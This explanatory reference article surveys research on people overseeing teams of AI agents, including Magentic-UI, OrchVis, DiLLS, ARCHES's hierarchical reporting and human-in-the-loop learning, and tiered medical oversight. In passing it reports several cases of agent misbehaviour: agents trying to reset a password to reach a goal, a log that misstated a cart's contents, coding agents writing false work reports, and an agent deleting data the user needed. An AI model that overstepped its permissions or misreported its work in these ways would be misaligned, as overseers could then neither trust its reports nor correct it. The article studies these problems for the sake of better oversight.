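| None | 30.3% | none |
| A stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for the task | 51.9% | 10% |

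The low rates of asking for help understate the simulated user's role. The simulated user also commented on the plan before work began and supplied its own answer whenever the agents had none, which happened in 18% of tasks with the human-written plan. The experiment doesn't separate these contributions. Microsoft's researchers regard the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any moment. But a real person who delegates a task seldom has a written plan for solving it, and may not be paying attention.

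The agents also ask for help only if they detect that they are stuck. A worker that has found "$62" on a price list has no sign that it needs help.

Twelve employees of a large technology company then tried the system for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They gave Magentic-UI 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Many found long task histories overwhelming.

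*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same sessions, participants and agents together got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

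In the failed pizza order, the log itself was wrong. It recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant read it and believed it, but the browser showed two. Opening a log doesn't help if the agent wrote it wrongly, unless the person also checks what it describes.

### Layers that open

Zhou's OrchVis separates goals from the tasks that achieve them. In a travel example, the person first sees the goals, which are a flight, a hotel and an itinerary, and can edit them before work starts. The tasks, tool calls and assigned agents are in a lower layer, hidden unless the person opens it.

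The system turns each goal into conditions that software can check, some of them hard (they must hold) and some soft (preferences). During the run, a verifier reports whether each goal has been achieved and gives it a score:

S = (hard conditions met ÷ all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met ÷ all soft conditions)

where λ sets the weight of the preferences. The score alone could mislead. With λ at 0.5, a result that meets three of four hard conditions and every preference scores 1.25, while one that meets all four hard conditions and no preferences scores 1. The separate report of whether the goal has been achieved guards against choosing the first.

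If two goals conflict, such as an outbound flight and an evening show, OrchVis marks them, suggests repairs and pauses only the affected branches. The person can decide while the hotel search continues. OrchVis could suit the bicycle maker if "price valid for 400 frames" were one of the hard conditions. When the evidence is ordinary text, though, the verifier still depends on a language model to extract the figures. The design also hides the steps behind any goal that counts as achieved, so the person might not notice if an agent reached a goal by resetting a password, as Magentic-One's agents tried to do. Zhou reports no user study and lists one as future work.

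*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for developers who want to know why a team of agents failed. The interface has been through a small trial. Its top layer lists each plan, the status of every step, and the points where the team replaced one plan with another. A developer can open a step to see its operations, then open an operation to read the raw log.

Twelve developers each diagnosed two failed Magentic-One runs, one with DiLLS and one with only the chronological log. They had 20 minutes for each run.

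| | Log only | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures reported by all three people on a case | 20% | 58% |

DiLLS helped most with finding poor plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see in a log because the reader has to compare passages far apart. Participants had to support each failure they reported with evidence because the study had no answer key. Their greater agreement may mean that they were right more often, or that the same summary drew everyone's attention to the same places.

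DiLLS prompts the agents for progress reports, so its summaries contain the agents' own judgements. In one case the top layer was misleading. The agents reported progress, but a participant noticed that their new plan had led them to the same web address as the old one, still without the information they needed. The log was two clicks away, so she opened the details and concluded that the agents had not taken the earlier plans fully into account.

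She also had a reason to look beneath the summary, since the researchers had chosen runs with wrong answers. The bicycle maker's manager has a table of plausible prices and no warning that any of them might be wrong.

### Linking a claim to its evidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put people closer to the manager's position by showing them finished answers and asking whether each was correct. They first compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written account with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, shown with the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked account and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested on different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong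 answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides that process.

For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI record. Half the answers were wrong. (The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and averages.)

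| | Ordinary record | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The two extra correct judgements were both about correct answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary record. Participants missed 11 wrong answers with each interface, and they were more confident in those mistakes when using the linked checklist. The time saving is uncertain because there were so few participants.

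The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a green check mark. In a finished product, a model would presumably write the checklist and could add its own mistakes.

Links still let a reader check a claim in a way that a description does not. A manager who reads "Checked five suppliers' price lists" can only believe it or not, while a link to supplier C's list, like a citation in Claude's Research feature, can lead to the footnote. A difficulty remains for one participant, who could not check whether the agent had searched thoroughly: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

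Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HTN-Orchestrate*, build the links into the worker's report. Their system has a planner at the top, a lead agent for each part of the task, and workers below. A research worker has to mark each constraint as supported, contradicted or unresolved, give its sources, and note any conflicts between them. For supplier C, such a report might look like this:

```
Scope:        supplier C: price, delivery time
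Finding:      $62 a frame, six weeks
Constraints:  price valid for 400 frames   UNRESOLVED
              delivery time stated         SUPPORTED
Evidence:     supplier C's online price list
Confidence:   0.8
Conflicts:    none
```

The line marked "unresolved" would show the gap that "$62, six weeks" hides, but it can appear only if the worker has been told about the 400 frames. HTN-Orchestrate gives every lead agent the original task, so the limit would reach at least the lead agents if the manager had put it in the request instead of mentioning it earlier in the conversation.

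At the higher levels of HTN-Orchestrate, each part of the task has a short summary and a reference to the full result. The system normally combines the summaries, but an agent could use the reference to write a new summary from fuller material. In Yibo Liu's relay, this worked better than summarising a summary. When a plan fails and the planner starts again, it keeps only facts that come with a word-for-word quotation and a source.

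HTN-Orchestrate answered 89.7% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 87.3% for a simpler team using the same model. Deng and colleagues measured the effects of three features by switching them off one at a time, but they did not do this for the report format, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. They also did not test the format with human readers. The format helps agents check one another, but someone would still have to design a screen that shows a supervisor the unresolved lines.

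A link can also lead to the process that produced an answer instead of the evidence for it. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a control-room assistant for mines that accompanies each answer with a list of the calls to specialised agents that produced it. A dispatcher can see that the lead agent consulted the truck-performance agent, which helps reconstruct a decision later, but the list does not establish that the truck data supported the answer. So far the prototype has yielded only preliminary figures for cost and speed.

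### Inspecting afterwards and stepping in

DiLLS works on finished runs, while Magentic-UI and OrchVis also let a person intervene during a run. After a run ends, a person can see the whole record and the outcome, but it is too late to recall an email or cancel a delivered order. A person watching the run can stop such actions before they happen, but has to be present at the time and judge each step before its consequences are clear.

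Few people want to watch an agent the whole time. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that doing so "defeats the whole purpose". But in the study's aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. One noticed because Magentic-UI asked about it, and the other because they happened to be looking at the screen.

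Approval requests are meant to spare people from watching the agents, but each request interrupts the person. Half the participants thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a cart, though several wanted a say over payments. The requests also depend on whether an action is hard to undo, so they can miss errors that aren't actions, such as assuming that a family lives out of state or leaving a footnote out of a report. An approval system could work perfectly and still not stop the agents where the supplier comparison went wrong.

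The research review in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews with seventeen developers, who said they mostly made spot checks. It also cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users came across more than it affected their ability to correct them.

A model might help by pointing to the decisions most worth checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of this called FeedbackTrace, built from real sessions in which a user objected to something important that an agent had done. In one example, an agent that was cleaning up deleted saved data that the user needed to keep. Without seeing the objection, a monitoring model has to find the decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm. Every case comes from a mistake that a user caught,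 so the test can't measure how well a monitor would find the ones that users miss.

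## What did ARCHES propose in 2020?

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal outlined a hierarchy of AI systems in which people at every level could answer the systems' questions. Magentic-UI, OrchVis and the linked checklist came later and were instead designed for one person who oversees a team of agents. The technical work Critch and Krueger cite for their idea comes mainly from reinforcement learning, and the idea does not depend on language models.

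The proposal takes up about four pages of a survey of 29 research directions. For most directions, Critch and Krueger give a comparison with human society, explain how the research might help prevent human extinction, point to existing work, and describe how the research could make matters worse. They don't rank the directions or argue that extinction is likely. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch called the survey "a view rather than a plan".

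### One stakeholder, many AI systems

Critch and Krueger thought the AI of 2020 was too limited to threaten human survival. They were concerned about future technology they called "prepotent", meaning it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. Such technology would not have to be better than people at everything, and it could consist of many systems that are each harmless on their own. People would therefore have to understand what the systems were doing before the change began.

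Critch and Krueger's hierarchy can also be applied to work that poses no such danger, such as comparing bicycle frames, because they model it on an ordinary company and note that many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts.

ARCHES sorts its research directions by the number of people and AI systems involved. Orchestrator–worker systems belong under "single/multi", in which several AI systems serve one human stakeholder. The stakeholder can be an institution if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. The bicycle maker could count as a single stakeholder even if its purchasing manager, warehouse supervisor and quality inspector all answered questions.

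Roughly, AI systems count as separate if each runs on its own real or virtual hardware and exchanges much less information with the others than it handles internally. The workers in the supplier comparison fit the second condition well, since each passes on only a small part of what it reads.

Critch and Krueger also distinguish three things a person needs when delegating to AI systems: to understand them, to instruct them, and to regain control if that fails. Direction 16 covers understanding and Direction 17 covers instruction. For control over several systems at once, they describe problems but propose no research directions. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one agent, for instance, may be unsafe for all of them together, just as a hospital can safely lose one doctor to illness for a day but not all of them.

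### Direction 16: reports that people can read and question

Direction 16, interpretable hierarchical reporting, is about AI systems that report to one another and to people as a company's staff do. Critch and Krueger compare the person at the top to the chief executive of a corporation with thousands of employees. She can't follow every operation, so she meets a few managers. They give her summaries she can understand, provide details when she asks, and leave a limited number of questions to her judgement. Each manager reviews other employees in a similar way, and the chief executive can also ask about reports from lower levels.

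ARCHES proposed that some AI systems could act as "middle management", writing reports and questions for people or other AI systems. The systems might also have to keep records of their communications, like a company's paper trail, so that people could inspect how the systems reached a decision.

Critch and Krueger imagine a future in which AI systems carry out huge numbers of business deals. Governments have relied on the documents that people produce when they do business. Without similar documents from AI systems, governments and companies would have to choose between requiring people to write the reports, which would reduce profits, and letting the systems run with little oversight. Cheap, readable reports would make it less tempting to give up oversight.

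A hierarchy also extends supervision quickly, because each new layer multiplies the number of workers while the person at the top still deals with only a few managers. Williamson's model of the firm includes the same multiplication but subtracts a loss at each level. Critch and Krueger do not estimate this loss. A forum post, *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, expresses more worry about automated management. Its author expects longer chains of automation, with poorly specified tasks, opaque models and unclear feedback on the overall process, and leaves open how likely such chains are to include no people.

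As a starting point for experiments, Critch and Krueger suggest letting AI systems learn what to report upward, then requiring the reports to be understandable to people. Human feedback and language-processing software would enforce this requirement. But they say it is unclear how to ensure these reports reflect reality and aren't just "rationalizations".

ARCHES explains this worry in an earlier research direction, about single AI systems. A 2016 method explained image classifications in ordinary language, but its explanations did not always match how the system had reached its decision. Training could make this worse if people reward explanations for being convincing, because a system that has made a mistake would then earn its reward by hiding it. Suppose the worker on supplier C picks $62 because it is the first figure on the page, then writes that $62 is "the supplier's standard price".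 The manager can easily read this explanation, but it is false.

Readable messages between AI systems were still a research goal in 2020, but language models have since made this part of Direction 16 much easier. Today's lead agents and workers write to one another in ordinary language by default. Making the messages accurate is still difficult, as the false claims in coding agents' work reports show.

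### Direction 17: questions that travel upward

In Direction 17, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning (HHL), AI systems send questions as well as reports. A system asks a higher one for help when it lacks the information or training to act safely and well. People answer some of these questions, and the systems learn from their feedback. Critch and Krueger define the aim as a hierarchy "compatible with real-time human oversight at each level".

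In the supplier comparison, the worker on supplier C would find one price for orders of 1,000 frames and another for smaller orders. It would ask the lead agent how many frames the company wants. The lead agent has the 400-frame limit in its context window, so it could answer without asking the manager. If the manager had never mentioned the warehouse, the lead agent would pass the question to the manager. The system would then use the answer to choose the right price and, if it learned from the exchange, include the order size in its briefs next time.

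People can answer only a small share of the questions that a large hierarchy might produce. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest active learning, in which a system asks about the areas where it is most uncertain. Each system would also have to take many actions while its human supervisor judged only a few of them. Dario Amodei and colleagues had called this problem "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their approaches include semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a reward for only some of its attempts and has to learn from the rest without one. The supervisor could also give information about many decisions together, or rough hints about which were good.

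Sparse feedback can reinforce flaws that the supervisor misses. If a manager marks 20 of 1,000 supplier reports and doesn't notice that several of them leave out minimum orders, the system may learn that such reports are good. Critch and Krueger describe sparse rewards as only part of the solution. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Yan and Zachary Lipton, later examined whether a hierarchy can make better use of limited human feedback, since people need a long time to read and judge large outputs.

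A system that asks questions when it is uncertain must also recognise what it doesn't know, and a worker that overlooks the footnote would not. Two other directions in ARCHES could help. One is calibrated confidence, where a system that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. A low figure could trigger a check by a person. The other is deference, where a system leaves certain decisions to people even when it is confident it knows better, as a doctor must ask for a patient's consent. A rule of deference could send every choice of supplier to the manager, along with the order size behind each price. But Critch and Krueger warn against too much deference. Many people could suffer if the system running a city's electricity grid obeyed one person's decision to shut it down.

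ARCHES compares HHL to financial auditing. California requires charities with annual revenue of $2 million or more to have an independent accountant audit them every year. If the state's tax board tried to audit every company itself, the volume of information would overwhelm it. Auditing firms form a layer between the board and the companies, and their number can grow with the number of organisations that need auditing. The comparison explains why a large hierarchy might need people in the middle. It fits the rest of the proposal less well, because an annual audit reviews finished work, while HHL calls for oversight in real time and lets the supervised system initiate queries.

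### Who should answer?

Critch and Krueger consider two versions of HHL, one in which people answer questions only at the top of the hierarchy and one in which they do so at all or most levels. In the top-only version, the bicycle maker's purchasing manager would answer every question that the agents couldn't settle among themselves. With people at several levels, the warehouse supervisor could tell a worker how many frames would fit, the quality inspector could decide how many late deliveries make a supplier unreliable, and the manager would get only the remaining questions.

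They think the version with people at more levels "would seem better", for three main reasons:

- **Accountability:** many laws and customs already assign responsibility within hierarchies. People at each level could check the AI systems against company policies and the law, and these rules would carry weight partly because an individual who neglected them could face punishment. Critch and Krueger admit that such responsibility might feel daunting.
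- **Jobs:** more people in the hierarchy means more work for people. In ARCHES, job losses matter for survival as well as income. If machine-run companies could sustain an economy without people, humanity would lose the economic leverage to influence what those companies did to the environment.
- **Human skills:** people who leave all the work to machines may become worse at making decisions. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch describes people failing to notice that they should be pressing the stop buttons. The benefit applies only if the roles exercise valuable skills, so approving requests all day without reading them would presumably not count.

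Under Direction 16, ARCHES adds that people at more levels might keep the whole system easier to understand. These arguments are based on plausibility. ARCHES contains no experiment comparing the two versions, and its case for more people doesn't rest on evidence that they would catch more errors.

The extra people could also be expensive. If each supervisor oversees five agents, a hierarchy with 125 workers at the bottom has 31 supervising agents (1 + 5 + 25). Giving each its own human overseer takes 31 people, while the top-only version needs one person to answer questions. Critch and Krueger do not estimate the cost, but they expect that some institutions would rather go faster with fewer people.

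### When HHL may fail to reduce risk

That preference for speed is part of one of the four conditions under which Critch and Krueger say HHL may fail to reduce existential risk:

1. The institution doesn't involve enough people, perhaps because it wants to work faster or avoid accountability.
2. The people can't understand the AI systems well enough, because research on Direction 16 has made too little progress or the institution hasn't applied it.
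3. The people aren't motivated enough to think about and prevent catastrophes that have never happened before.
4. The people are uncomfortable discussing or reporting their concerns about such catastrophes.

People are useful in the hierarchy because they can be held accountable, but that accountability may also give a company a reason to leave them out. An employee who fears blame may also be slow to report a problem.

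If HHL fails in one of these ways, the research may still make AI systems more capable, because hierarchies are useful for getting work done. Critch says in the Future of Life Institute interview that better tools for understanding AI systems would let an institution instruct more of them at once. Competing institutions might then each run many systems that they understood individually, while nobody understood the combined effect.

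In a later post, Critch scored ten existing areas of AI research on how much they help existential safety. Interpretability and accountability got the highest score, 8 out of 10. Research on training several agents together got 2, because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. The post includes a category for one person with several AI systems, but Critch placed none of the ten areas in it.

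### Five tests for a system

ARCHES has no checklist for deciding whether a system follows its proposal, so the five tests below are this reference's own interpretation of Directions 16 and 17.

| Test | Basis in ARCHES | In the supplier comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The system has layers of AI systems | Both directions describe AI systems arranged in a hierarchy | A lead agent directs five workers |
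| Queries travel upward | Lower systems ask higher ones when they lack information or training | The worker on supplier C can ask how many frames the company wants |
| People can answer at more than one level in real time | The definition of HHL calls for human oversight at each level | The warehouse supervisor can answer that worker during the search |
| The system learns from the answers | HHL is a form of learning from sparse human feedback | Next year's briefs include the order size without a reminder |
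| People can open reports for detail | The chief executive receives further details on request | The manager can go from "$62" to the worker's report and the price list |

Some systems will be borderline. For example, if workers can send up only requests for permission, the system passes the test on queries in a narrow sense.

The test on people follows Critch and Krueger's definition, which requires the hierarchy to be compatible with oversight at each level. One version they describe would fail the test because people could answer only at the top. A system can pass if people could answer at several levels, even if the company using it has put someone only at the top.

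In 2020, "learning" would normally have meant training that changes the AI system itself. In a looser sense, it would also include saving an instruction that changes how the system handles later tasks. An answer that affects only the current task isn't learning in either sense.

The test on opening reports comes from Direction 16, but it also matters for HHL, because one of the four reasons HHL may fail is that people can't understand the systems. The other three depend on the institution and its staff, so inspecting the software would not reveal them. For example, a company could buy a system that passes all five tests and has room for 31 people to answer questions, then assign only one person to answer them.

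## Does any existing design follow the ARCHES proposal?

None of the six systems in the table below passes all five tests drawn from Directions 16 and 17 of ARCHES. Most have layers of AI systems and a record a person can open. They mostly lack people who can answer at more than one level, and a way to carry those answers to later tasks.

In the table, "no" means the published description doesn't include the feature, so an unpublished version could still have it. "Optional" means a developer can add it.

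| System | Layers of AI systems | Queries travel upward | People can answer at several levels | Learns from the answers | Reports open for detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Optional: a developer can build a lead agent | Optional: agents can question a lead agent or a person | Optional: each agent has its own setting for human input | No: answers stay in the conversation | Yes: people can read the agents' messages |
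| Magentic-One | Yes: an Orchestrator directs four workers | No: workers return results, with no step for asking | No: one person sets the task | No: the ledgers cover one task | Yes: each run leaves a trace |
| Magentic-UI | Yes: an Orchestrator directs workers | Yes: the Orchestrator can question the user | Partly: one user can edit the plan and take over a worker's browser | Partly: saved plans keep the user's corrections | Yes: steps expand into actions and screenshots |
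| Claude's Research | Yes: a lead agent directs parallel workers | No: workers return only findings | No: one person asks and receives a report | No: nothing carries over | Partly: citations lead to sources, not to worker reports |
| Anthropic's 1,000 agents | Yes: one lead and 999 workers | Yes: workers could ask the lead | No: nobody directed the run | No: people gave no answers | Yes: people can search the database and repository |
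| OrchVis | Yes: a lead agent directs workers | Yes: conflicts between goals go to the person | No: one person decides about goals | No: nothing carries over | Yes: goals open into tasks and tool calls |

Magentic-UI comes closest to the ARCHES proposal. Its user can oversee both the plan and a worker's actions, though one person has to do all the overseeing. Its saved plans count as learning only in the looser sense, since the model itself does not change. A developer could use AutoGen to build a team that passes every test except the one on learning, but by default AutoGen requests human input only when a conversation is about to end.

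The thousand-agent team had half of what Direction 17 describes, because its workers could ask the lead questions but the lead had no person to ask.

### Likeness and influence

A system can resemble hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning (HHL) even if its designers never read ARCHES. Searches of the preprint server arXiv and the web for the full phrase found no other work that uses it. These searches would miss a paper that cites ARCHES but describes the idea in different words.

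Two of the papers closest to the ARCHES proposal, one on medical agents and one on learning from feedback in a hierarchy, do not cite ARCHES. Both cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from which Critch and Krueger took the problem of scalable oversight, so the similarity could come from this shared source.

Parts of the idea are also older than ARCHES. Le, Jiang and colleagues combined different kinds of expert feedback at different levels of a learning system in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Critch and Krueger called hierarchical learning "neither new nor neglected". They added the idea of putting people at most levels for safety and accountability. Four years after ARCHES, *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) found that hierarchical methods usually had only two levels and took human feedback at just one of them. It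 called for research on networks of people and agents at several levels, which is close to what ARCHES had asked for.

### Medical cases that pass up three tiers

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges AI agents like the staff of a hospital, where a nurse may pass a difficult case to a physician, who may pass it to a specialist. One agent decides which specialties a case needs, and another assigns agents with those specialties to three tiers, with at most three agents in the lowest tier, two in the middle and one at the top.

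Each agent reads the case and returns a risk level, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. One recommendation to escalate is enough to propose sending the case to the tier above, which can discuss it with the tier below before accepting or refusing it. Another agent then reads the opinions from all the tiers involved and writes the final assessment.

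Upper tiers accepted 85.0% of the cases that came from the lowest tier and 70.1% of those from the middle tier. If these rates applied independently, a case that both lower tiers wanted to escalate would reach the top about 60% of the time (0.85 × 0.701). The rates do not show how many of the refused cases needed a closer look.

An orchestrator's workers examine different parts of a task, but here every tier examines the same case. A specialist agent can therefore notice a drug interaction that a lower agent missed, as long as some lower agent escalated the case. This makes the lowest tier important. Safety scores fell most when the researchers removed all three of its agents and least when they removed the one at the top, although removing three agents is also a bigger change. Better evidence is that using the strongest model in the lowest tier, with weaker models above, gave nearly the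 same safety as using it everywhere.

The system decides whether to request human involvement after the agents have finished escalating. It tended to do so when its last agent was more confident, because it had rated many of those cases as high or critical risk. That resembles what ARCHES calls deference.

Six doctors tested the system on 20 triage scenarios, which require deciding which patients to treat first. They made their own decisions, then reviewed a flowchart of the agents' assessments and could comment on any agent's reasoning. The system got 8 scenarios right without the doctors' feedback and 12 with it, and the feedback never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The doctors' own decisions were right 51.8% of the time on average, but the system had their comments as well as its own agents' opinions, so it had more input than any one doctor.

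The doctors' agreement on whether each case needed human oversight was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Their agreement on whether the system's recommendations were appropriate was only 0.26, and they did not agree at all on how well it had dealt with safety risks (−0.10). If doctors disagree this much, a system that learned from their answers would also need a way to resolve conflicting answers.

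Tiered Agentic Oversight passes the tests on layers, upward queries and open reports. It fails the test on having people at several levels, because a person comes in only after the last escalation. The doctors could comment on agents in every tier, but only on finished assessments. The design also fails the test on learning, because Kim and colleagues describe no way for a doctor's correction to change how the agents handle the next patient.

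### People and agents in one channel

Some workplaces already let several people answer the same agents. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes agents that work with many people at once in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Each agent has its own login, memory and role, such as analysing data or enforcing a design standard. Some start other agents for particular tasks. An engineering team at Anthropic keeps a roster of what each person and agent does.

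In one example, an engineering leader had taken over a team with a large backlog. One group of agents read every item, checked whether anyone was working on it, and rated the unclaimed ones for complexity. Another group wrote code changes for the low- and medium-complexity items. At first, people reviewed every decision and marked those that needed human input. Later they taught the agents to bring such decisions directly to a person. The agents also compiled a weekly report of "lessons & missteps" to avoid repeating their mistakes.

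Later, the leader taught the agents to save up questions so that a person could answer them together, to repeat the necessary background, and to limit how much each person sees at once. Some staff have an agent that only decides which messages to pass to people, which is close to the "middle management" that Critch and Krueger imagined. Others limit the agents' daily work so that people can review it properly and keep up skills they value. ARCHES gave the loss of such skills as one reason to keep people in the hierarchy.

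Through such a channel, the bicycle maker's warehouse supervisor could answer the worker on supplier C directly. The next comparison would include the 400-frame limit if someone added it to the agents' written instructions.

These workplaces are the nearest match to HHL. They pass the tests on upward queries and open reports, and also the test on learning if learning is read in the looser sense. They only partly pass the other two. Some agents direct or filter the work of others, and several people can answer, but Anthropic organises people by role rather than by level in a hierarchy.

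The evidence is one article by Anthropic, which describes the company's own practice and promotes Claude Tag, its product for such teams. Anthropic reports that engineers had agents handle 500 bug fixes independently, but gives no error rate. It also doesn't report how many questions the filtering agents held back, or whether any of those questions mattered.

### Learning when to ask

An agent can send a question upward only if it notices that it needs an answer. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task they removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts. One database task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. The agents could question a language model that simulated a person and revealed a missing fact only when asked about that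 fact specifically.

The score for asking combines precision (P), the share of questions that were relevant, with recall (R), the share of gaps that the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%. If only four of the questions are relevant, its precision is 8% and its score is 14.5%. Asking about everything is therefore a poor strategy, as it would be with a busy supervisor.

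Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to ask for some of them. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores don't measure how well current agents ask for missing facts.

In another test, Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it had just the text of the tasks. Most of the useful questions came up only after the work had begun. A lead agent that writes its briefs before anyone has opened a price list faces a similar difficulty, which is a good reason to let workers ask questions during a task.

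Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, using a reward based on Ask-F1. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. This passes the test on upward queries, but the agent worked alone. The reward came from a program that had a list of the gaps, so the model learned when to ask without human feedback.

When several agents report to one person, their questions also compete for that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites an internal study at Anthropic in which employees juggled requests from agents and built tools to sort them. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent lacks one fact. It can search old records for that fact, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or do work that does not depend on it.

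Let p be the chance that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose the worker on supplier C looks for the usual order size in past orders, with p = 0.5 and α = 0.6. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 8%. Each failure makes it more likely that the records lack the answer, so at some point it is better to ask.

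An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early, because it can keep working while the question waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so a method that ranks each one separately cannot always pick the right one. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay the other. Across 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

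The method passes only the test on upward queries. One program handles every question for one person, with no layers and no learning. It also assumes that each agent identifies the fact it lacks, which the worker on supplier C did not do.

### What lead agents are rewarded for

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would train lead agents instead of relying on hand-written rules like those for Claude's Research feature. Moonshot has since trained Kimi's lead agent this way.

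*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Chenchen Zhang's survey of 84 works up to May 2026, sorts the rewards into eight families: the team's result, each agent's result, performance in a role, individual steps, tool calls, debate between agents, the quality of the orchestration, and mixtures of these. The rewards come from checks against known answers, scoring guides, measurements such as speed, and models acting as judges. No family is based on people answering agents' questions. A judging model may have learned from human ratings, but those ratings do not come from someone overseeing the agents at work.

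The reward for Kimi's lead agent is a mixture:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term rewards success at the task. The other two reward working in parallel and having every worker finish, and Moonshot phases them out during training. In the first stage, the workers stay fixed and only the lead agent learns.

Rewarding task success could still teach a lead agent to consult people, if the training included someone to ask and asking improved the result. Without such a person, asking doesn't increase the agent's reward, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a confirmed answer. Trinh and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmarks that score only the final result.

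Zhang also found no work that trains agents for steerability, meaning that a person can step in partway and have a correction apply to the rest of the task. If the bicycle maker's manager mentions the 400-frame limit after three workers have reported, the lead agent must read the message and then work out which prices to check again and which workers need new briefs. The survey covers one person's selection of work, and companies may use unpublished methods. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have not disclosed whether they train the models behind Codex and Claude Code to coordinate teams.

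Yan and Lipton's work is much closer to the learning part of HHL, though it is only theoretical. They assume that people can judge short outputs reliably but not long ones. In their example, a high-level system chooses the arguments for an essay and lower-level systems write them out. If people give numerical scores, feedback on the written passages is enough to train both levels, and the shortfalls of the lower-level systems add up rather than multiply.

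If people can only say which of two versions is better, they may also have to compare the high-level plans. They could judge each plan by assuming the lower-level systems will carry it out perfectly, which is easier, or by considering how those systems would carry it out now. The easier method gives biased feedback. Halving the part of the error that depends on lower-level comparisons takes about 16 times as many of those comparisons with the easier method and about 4 times as many with the harder one. Yan and Lipton recommend using only lower-level feedback whenever it is sufficient.

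In this theory, people can teach a system at two levels, and the algorithm chooses which examples to show them. But people judge finished attempts instead of answering questions during the work. Yan and Lipton did not test the method on real people, and the theory assumes that someone has already chosen good intermediate goals.

### Who would answer 999 workers?

Suppose each of the 999 workers in Anthropic's team asked one question an hour, and a person took two minutes to answer it. Each hour's questions would take 1,998 minutes, or 33.3 hours, to answer, so 33 people answering without a pause would fall slightly behind. If each person spent 48 minutes of every hour answering, the team would need 42 people. Over the 28.7 hours of the Fermat run, they would answer about 28,700 questions.

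Agents in the middle could settle most of these questions themselves. Suppose each layer settles 90% of the questions it receives and passes on the rest. Suppose also that ten of the 999 questions need a person, and that each layer wrongly settles 10% of whichever of those ten reach it.

| Layers of middle agents | Questions that reach people each hour | Full-time people needed | Important questions wrongly settled each hour |
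|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

With two layers, one person could answer every question that reached them in 20 minutes of each hour. But over a 28.7-hour run, the middle agents would settle about 55 questions that they should have passed to the person. The rates are invented, and real ones would vary with the task.

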